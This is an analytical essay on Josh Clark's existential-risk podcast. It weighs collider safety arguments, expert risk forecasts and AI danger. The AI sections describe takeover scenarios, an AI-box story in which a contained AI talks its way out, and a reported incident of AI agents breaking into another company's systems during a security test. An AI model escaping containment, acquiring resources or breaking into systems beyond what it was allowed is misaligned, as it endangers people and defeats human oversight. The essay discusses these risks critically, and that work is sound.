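The 2003 safety argument relied on Hawking radiation, the process by which Stephen Hawking thought black holes lose mass. If he was right, a particle-sized black hole would evaporate almost instantly, before it could swallow anything. But a few physicists had begun to question the theory, and Clark says this made the theory too weak to "bet the survival of the planet on". No experiment had detected the radiation directly.

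Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, agree that Hawking's original derivation has a questionable step, but point out that physicists have since reached the same result in several other ways. Clark leaves out a more general reason to expect decay. In quantum physics, a heavy object breaks up into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it, and no known law would stop a black hole made from ordinary particles from decaying. Such a black hole should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, whatever the details of Hawking's theory.

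CERN also relied on the argument that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been making similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Clark raises a good objection. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, like a car running into a parked one, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving and could pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so their products are slower and some might stay on Earth.

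This applies only to black holes without an electric charge. Most would start out charged, because they would form from charged quarks, and matter slows charged objects down. Giddings and Mangano calculate that the Earth would stop such black holes up to a mass of about 7 TeV and that the Sun would stop heavier ones, yet both the Earth and the Sun have survived. A black hole could lose its charge, but this relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. If black holes don't evaporate because those principles fail, they probably keep their charge too, and the cosmic-ray argument still works. Clark also goes too far in saying that an LHC black hole would "stay put", since most would leave the collision fast enough to escape the Earth's gravity.

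Giddings and Mangano still considered a black hole that is both stable and neutral. They looked at white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, whose matter would slow even a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray. If such black holes grew quickly, they would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers have observed to be more than a billion years old. Clark credits the argument to CERN and doesn't mention that Giddings helped write it, though he uses Giddings's "factory" paper to show the danger.

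The calculation depends on the distance below which extra dimensions would make gravity stronger than usual. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer than the solar system's natural lifetime to grow dangerous. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, the white dwarfs should already be gone. Together, the two ranges cover every possible distance, so no value would put the Earth in danger and let the stars survive. The white dwarfs' survival therefore rules out the case Clark warns about, in which a black hole destroys the Earth in 300,000 years. The calculation also uses the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars, which makes the result more convincing.

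### If Hawking was right

Clark's most original claim is that microscopic black holes are dangerous whether or not Hawking was right that they evaporate. If they don't, they might consume the Earth. If they do, an evaporating black hole might start a bubble of vacuum decay, as a scratch in a pot gives boiling water a place to form bubbles.

The idea comes from real research. In *Vacuum metastability with black holes*, Burda, Gregory and Moss (2015) calculated that, for some values of the relevant quantities, a small black hole can trigger vacuum decay before it finishes evaporating. *Higgs Cosmology and Dark Matter* (2018) gives the mass of such black holes as 10⁵ to 10⁹ times the Planck mass, or roughly a gram to ten kilograms. They are tiny, but more than 10¹⁹ times heavier than anything the LHC could make. Extra dimensions would change the calculation, and Burda and colleagues discuss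 black holes produced by particle collisions.

Strumia disputes the effect in *Black holes don't source fast Higgs vacuum decay* (2022), arguing that the rate remains negligible. In *Destroying the universe*, djbinder reviews both sides and gives an 80 percent chance that the sceptics are right, but admits to lacking the expertise to judge the details.

The safety of the LHC doesn't depend on which side is right. If its collisions could make black holes that evaporate and trigger decay, cosmic rays would have made them too. Clark's distinction between a parked car and a head-on crash doesn't matter here, because the black hole would evaporate almost at once wherever it was going, and the bubble would then spread in every direction. *Connecting the Higgs Potential and Primordial Black Holes* (2019) applies the same reasoning to black holes left over from the early universe. If evaporation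 triggers decay, none of them can have evaporated anywhere that could have affected us by now. Together with the white dwarf evidence, which covers the case where Hawking was wrong about evaporation, the cosmic-ray evidence answers Clark's fear.

### What a clean record is worth

Clark warns against taking comfort from the LHC having run without a disaster. A CERN physicist told him that one could count how many times people have started a car without igniting the atmosphere, and use that to estimate the chance that the next start will ignite it. Clark calls the result a "lower bound", but it is an upper bound.

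N trials without a disaster rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any risk above about 3/N per trial. (With a risk of p per trial, the chance of N safe trials is about e^(−pN), which falls to 5 percent when pN is about 3.) Lipsitch and Inglesby applied this rule to laboratory infections. More trials lower the limit but not the risk. Clark is wrong to say that the first cars were more likely than modern ones to ignite the atmosphere; people just had less evidence that they wouldn't.

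Clark is right that the LHC's own record is weak evidence. After N safe collisions, the limit of 3/N on the risk per collision would still allow a 95 percent chance of disaster in the next N. Also, a slow-growing black hole from an earlier collision wouldn't be noticeable yet.

Ellis and colleagues estimate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes. The table applies the 3/N rule to their estimates.

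| Cosmic-ray collisions with | Equivalent LHC programmes | Upper bound on the risk of one programme |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 10⁵ | about 1 in 33,000 |
| The Sun | 10⁹ | about 1 in 330 million |
| Stars across the visible universe | 10³¹ | about 3 in 10³¹ |

These limits apply only where a natural collision would have had the same result as one in the collider. The last row is relevant to vacuum decay, which would spread from any star, although a bubble that started too far away would not have reached us yet. Neutral black holes could pass through both the Earth and the Sun, so Giddings and Mangano needed white dwarfs. The observer-selection objection also applies to our own survival, but Ord and colleagues report that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for it and still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

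### Larger colliders

Clark worries that future colliders will exceed the energies of cosmic rays, which would end the comparison with nature. That is a long way off. When a cosmic ray of energy E hits a proton of mass m at rest, most of the energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy available for making new particles is about

√(2Emc²)

For a cosmic ray of 10²⁰ electronvolts, near the highest observed, this comes to about 430 TeV. The LHC reaches 13.6 TeV, about 32 times less. The energy of a proton ring grows with its size and the strength of its magnets, so reaching 430 TeV with the LHC's magnets would take a ring about 850 kilometres around, compared with the LHC's 27.

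Physicists have proposed a 100 TeV collider, whose collisions would match those of cosmic rays with energies of about 5 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) examines the collider's safety and rules out stable charged black holes. Neutral ones need a new calculation because high-energy cosmic rays are much rarer than lower-energy ones, so white dwarfs have had fewer of the relevant collisions. Each large increase in collider energy therefore needs its own safety study, which makes Clark's point useful well before colliders exceed the energies found in nature.

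### When the safety argument may be wrong

Johnson tells Clark that it would be naive to think physicists have reached the point where their theories and assumptions will stop changing. Ord and colleagues make this doubt precise. A safety report gives the probability of a disaster X if its argument A is sound, but what we want is the overall probability:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

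If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if so, the overall risk is about one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. Nobody can be sure enough of an argument to justify a risk estimate below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* reports that Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a black-hole risk that low.

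Mistakes do happen in these risk assessments. One study of strangelets at RHIC put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance that something was wrong. Ord and colleagues also cite Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), which found errors in how versions of that study and Brookhaven's own report stated the odds. RHIC ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case had ignored observer selection.

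For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the risk from a flawed argument must then stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They consider it "overly bold" to assume this without further argument.

But there is a reasonable argument for it. Even if the white-dwarf calculation were wrong, a danger would also require extra dimensions, gravity that is strong at 1 TeV, and black holes that don't decay and stay neutral. djbinder notes that the Standard Model has passed every laboratory test for fifty years. The essay is less useful on black holes themselves. It calls tiny ones "rather pathetic", but its calculation assumes ordinary gravity, which isn't the case that worried people.

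Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for using several arguments, so that if one fails another may still hold. They also answer the complaint that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. They argue that because there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, dropping it is no more likely to do so than not dropping it. Their reasoning supports checking the work of safety panels much more strongly than it supports thinking that the LHC is dangerous.

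### CERN as its own judge

It also matters who does the checking. Johnson points out that CERN is a multibillion-dollar institution where thousands of people work, and that much of particle physics depends on the largest collider of the day. CERN's 2008 safety report had five authors, four of whom worked in its own theory division. One of those four, Mangano, was reviewing a case that rested partly on his own paper.

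Johnson's article *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how Giddings and Mangano gave that paper to the safety group before other scientists could see it. The group then stated the paper's conclusion more strongly than Giddings and Mangano had, and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee went further, calling the group's work "proof". This process is a poor way to catch mistakes, but it doesn't show that the physics is wrong, and the paper is now public.

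Whiteson gives Clark a more sympathetic explanation for such certainty. If physicists say that a disaster is very unlikely but possible, a headline may announce that a scientist thinks the world could end. In 2025, some physicists declined to take a survey by Stone and colleagues because they feared the media might misread the results as a warning about current experiments. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* avoids the problem by telling the public that the survival of dense stars "rules out" any dangerous black holes. Clark thinks this approach is risky because people will stop trusting scientists if they later learn about doubts the scientists had kept to themselves.

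He still commends CERN for investigating the danger, even though it did so only after others raised concerns, and wants other physicists to follow its example. Johnson, its most persistent critic in the episode, says he admires how freely it shares its data and papers, and that this openness made much of his research possible. Ord and colleagues suggest that future experiments add a "red team" to argue that the machine is dangerous, and that the two sides then take turns criticizing each other's work.

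## Why Clark puts AI first: evidence from expert judgement

Nobody has built a superintelligent machine, so there are no fossils or accident records to judge the danger by, and no natural comparison like cosmic rays. Clark relies on the judgement of people who have thought about it. In the StarTalk episode of 31 January 2019, a listener asked which existential risk is the biggest. Clark replied that "across the board" the people who think about these risks and warn others about them say it is probably AI. When Tyson asked whether he agreed, Clark said, "They've convinced me."

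Tyson was going to say an asteroid, because it would kill everyone "including the AI", but he liked Clark's answer better. His own answer was based only on how thoroughly a danger kills, not on how often it happens.

### From sorting balls to taking over

Clark set out the argument of his "Artificial Intelligence" episode, released on 16 November 2018, in TechRadar's *'AI could send us back to the stone age'*. He begins with a machine that may be superb at sorting red balls from green ones but can't do anything else, just as the chess computer Deep Blue could only play chess. A machine that could play chess, do taxes, speak Spanish and pick out a pie recipe would be getting close to human intelligence. Clark thinks neural networks, which learn patterns from examples instead of following human-written rules, have put such a machine within reach.

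The next step comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine better at it than any human could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In Clark's version, "we are toast" once an AI that writes code has kept rewriting itself until no human can match it.

An AI could harm people without hating them. Clark imagines a translation program that becomes superintelligent and competes with humans for land and materials to add more servers. In Bostrom's example, an AI told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

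"Friendliness" would prevent this. Clark defines it on StarTalk as an AI caring about humans as much as a machine can, and he warns against assuming that it would emerge as the machine got smarter. Intelligence in this argument means skill at reaching goals, so a machine built to translate would still have translation as its goal however skilful it became. Somebody would have to build friendliness in, which means deciding whose values to use and then explaining them to a machine. Clark notes that people are bad at making themselves clear even to each other. In Brooklyn Paper's *Doomsday talk*, published before a live show that January, he says that "we're releasing loaded guns out into the wild" without knowing how to fit a safety catch.

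His weakest claim, at least for 2018, is that the parts for a superintelligent machine already existed. In the closing episode, "End", he speaks of a "vast number of neural nets capable of recursive self improvement" that people deploy every day. The networks of 2018 could not improve themselves in this way. They adjusted their internal connections during training, but people chose the design, the data and the goal. Clark seems to have confused learning with redesigning oneself. AI has since moved towards what he described, and now writes much of the code at the companies that develop it.

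He also told Tyson that because superintelligence is possible, it could arrive at any time. That doesn't follow, because something can be possible in principle and still be decades of work away, as a crewed Moon landing was in 1900.

A different argument had persuaded Tyson. Suppose we lock a dangerous AI in a box and resolve never to let it out. The AI then says it has found a cure for your mother's disease but can't act on it from inside. Tyson concluded that the AI gets out every time. The story gives good reason to think people would struggle to contain a superintelligence, but it assumes that somebody has built one.

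### Biggest, soonest and rarest

Clark thinks AI is the largest risk, though most people have yet to recognize it, but he doesn't put it first on every scale. He calls biotechnology "maybe the most immediate" risk and the easiest to understand. Collider disasters are unlikely but have the widest reach, and some could threaten "the entire universe", according to the episode notes in iHeartPodcasts' *The End Of The World with Josh Clark* (2018). Clark considers natural risks rare.

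Clark explicitly ranks AI first. That he would rank biotechnology second is a fairly safe inference. On StarTalk, he lists ways we might wipe ourselves out, naming AI and a biotechnology accident first and adding a physics experiment at the end as something that might do it "even potentially".

This ranking depends heavily on whether humanity could recover. Clark told TechRadar that climate change could set humanity back to the Stone Age, but he doesn't count it as an existential risk because people could rebuild over tens of thousands of years. (The headline applies the Stone Age remark to AI.) The same test helps explain why AI would outrank a pandemic, which survivors could recover from. After an AI takeover, survivors would still have to deal with the AI.

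### One person decides for everyone

"The End of the World" presents the first atomic bomb test, in New Mexico in July 1945, as the model for every human-made risk. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn away the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the project at the time, asked for calculations. According to a 1959 interview he gave the writer Pearl Buck, he would have called off the test if the chance had been more than three in a million.

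Clark admits that this threshold is uncertain and that other physicists on the project denied there was any chance. The safety report by Teller and two colleagues is dated August 1946, a year after the test, not two years before it as Clark says, although physicists had worked on the problem during the war.

Clark praises Compton for taking the danger seriously, but objects that one man chose an acceptable risk for 2.3 billion people who didn't know about it. A three-in-a-million chance of killing them all comes to about 6,900 expected deaths. Clark sees the same pattern in AI, virology and particle physics. A few specialists, motivated by careers, money or national rivalry, make the decision, and the science is so new that they could be wrong. The dangers also add up, since any one disaster would be enough to cause human extinction.

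"Embracing Catastrophe", the episode before, is about why humanity handles such decisions badly. The reasons given in its notes are biased thinking, the failure of countries to work together, and a habit of treating future generations as freeloaders. In "End", Clark considers what to do about a country that insists on research the rest of the world has judged too dangerous. He says that in a "strictly rational" sense the logical response is to invade and topple its government, though he recognizes the terrible harm this would cause and doubts that people would do it.

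Even if we only count lives, this requires knowing how large the risk is. Tegmark and Bostrom put the chance of accelerators causing extinction at no more than one in a trillion per year. Against a risk that small, an invasion that killed a thousand people would do far more harm than it could be expected to prevent. Knowing that AI is the biggest risk wouldn't be enough either, because the biggest of several small risks may still be small.

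Clark's proposal is much milder. He wants a public movement like the one that followed *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. Governments set up environmental agencies within a decade of its publication. He told Tyson that humanity has a "very low chance" of reaching a safe technological maturity, yet called himself deeply hopeful. In December 2018 he was a guest on the Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond*, a podcast about reasons for optimism.

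### Do the experts agree?

Clark's "across the board" refers to people who study existential risk, and he knew that AI researchers were less convinced. He told TechRadar that the first step was to get them "to admit that this is an actual real problem", since many thought general intelligence was too far off to plan for.

Clark's own experts also had close ties to one another. Bostrom, Ord, Anders Sandberg and Sebastian Farquhar all belonged to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024. According to iHeartPodcasts' list of interviewees, at least one of the four appears in every episode except the two on biotechnology and physics, or eight of the ten. The three guests in the AI episode are the philosophers Bostrom, Farquhar and David Pearce, who had founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom. The four colleagues may be right, but they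 have read and discussed each other's work, so their agreement doesn't count as four independent confirmations. People who find the argument about AI convincing are also more likely to join such an institute.

Ord put numbers on the ranking in *The Precipice* (2020), which he was already writing when the series came out, according to EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018). He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural risks.

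In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) tried to change each other's minds. The table gives their median estimates beside Ord's.

| Forecaster | AI | Engineered pathogens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | 3.3% | Existential catastrophe within 100 years |
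| Specialists in each risk | 3% | 1% | Extinction by 2100 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.01% | Extinction by 2100 |

AI ranks first in every row, so Clark's ranking holds up well outside Oxford. But Ord's figure for AI is about 26 times that of the superforecasters, and his figure for pathogens is more than 300 times theirs. Different definitions may explain part of the gap for AI, because Ord also counts futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, but the tournament's figures don't include those futures. In the specialists' row, AI specialists supplied the 3 percent and biosecurity specialists the 1 percent, so each group was judging the danger it had chosen to work on.

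The order also depends on what counts as a disaster. For an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, superforecasters in the tournament put the chance at 4 percent for nuclear war, which has no episode in Clark's series, and about 2 percent for AI. The specialists still considered AI more likely to cause such an event, at 12 percent against 8 percent for nuclear war.

These forecasts predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, and the forecasters badly underestimated the AI progress that followed. The institute reported in 2025 that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year, and specialists had given it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. This is only a weak reason to distrust the lowest estimates of the risk from AI, because the forecasters who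 did better on such questions were not noticeably more worried about extinction.

Discussion doesn't seem to narrow the disagreement much. In 2023 the same institute had eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics discuss the question for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 percent and the sceptics' was about 0.1 percent, both close to their starting estimates.

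AI researchers have moved somewhat closer to Clark's view since 2018. In a survey of 2,778 of them in late 2023, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, found that 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard the term "instrumental convergence", which names one of the main arguments for that concern. The argument is that machines with very different goals would all seek resources, which is how Clark's translation program becomes dangerous.

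Neither survey included a ranking of AI against other dangers, and neither did the best-known public statement on the subject. Hundreds of experts signed that statement in May 2023, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural networks. They called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, which is a much weaker claim than saying AI comes first, and an easier one to sign.

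### The case that AI is ordinary

The computer scientist Cal Newport listened to a long interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. When Newport asked himself whether the interview had made him more afraid of extinction, he answered "no, not at all".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, give a fuller argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They separate what an AI can do from the power that people give it. Electricity took decades to change factories because owners had to rebuild them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time to limit what it can access, monitor it and correct mistakes. They also doubt Bostrom's kind of story, because a machine that took instructions literally enough to cause a disaster would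 fail at much simpler jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one.

This argument exposes a gap in Clark's account, which moves quickly from a program that improves its own code to a program that controls the world. But it relies on limits holding, and AI systems have already broken some. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories also offers little protection against software that can break into computers by itself. Still, a break-in is very far from extinction, and we can't tell from incidents like this one whether Ord's 10 percent or the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is closer to the truth.

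### When AI helps to make the pathogen

Clark treats AI and biotechnology as separate dangers, each with its own episode, which was reasonable in 2018. By 2025, AI developers considered help with biological weapons one of the main risks of their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July.

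AI can also design biological material directly. Scientists have used an AI model to write genomes for new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and built them in a laboratory. Some of them worked. Richard Moulange, who discussed the experiment with the interviewer Robert Wiblin, rejects the common saying that nature is the worst bioterrorist. He argues that engineers already make materials stronger than any in nature, and he sees no reason why pathogens should be different. Designing a virus that could cause a human pandemic would go well beyond this experiment, since bacteriophages can't infect people and the genome involved was very small.

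In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts how likely people were to cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that kills more than 100,000. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if an AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of them expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so by the time the institute published the results.

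Extinction would require a far worse catastrophe. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who wrote the survival study with Ord and later ran a biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said in August 2025 that the chance of a biological catastrophe ending humanity in our lifetimes was 1 to 3 percent. His estimate is close to Ord's 1 in 30, and both are far above the superforecasters' figure.

If someone uses an AI to design a virus that kills everyone, a forecaster could count it as either an AI risk or a biotechnology risk. Classifying such cases differently could change how far AI leads without changing the danger. The defences overlap too. The experts in the 2025 survey thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the yearly risk back down from 1.5 to 0.4 percent, and Clark had asked for DNA screening in his biotechnology episode.
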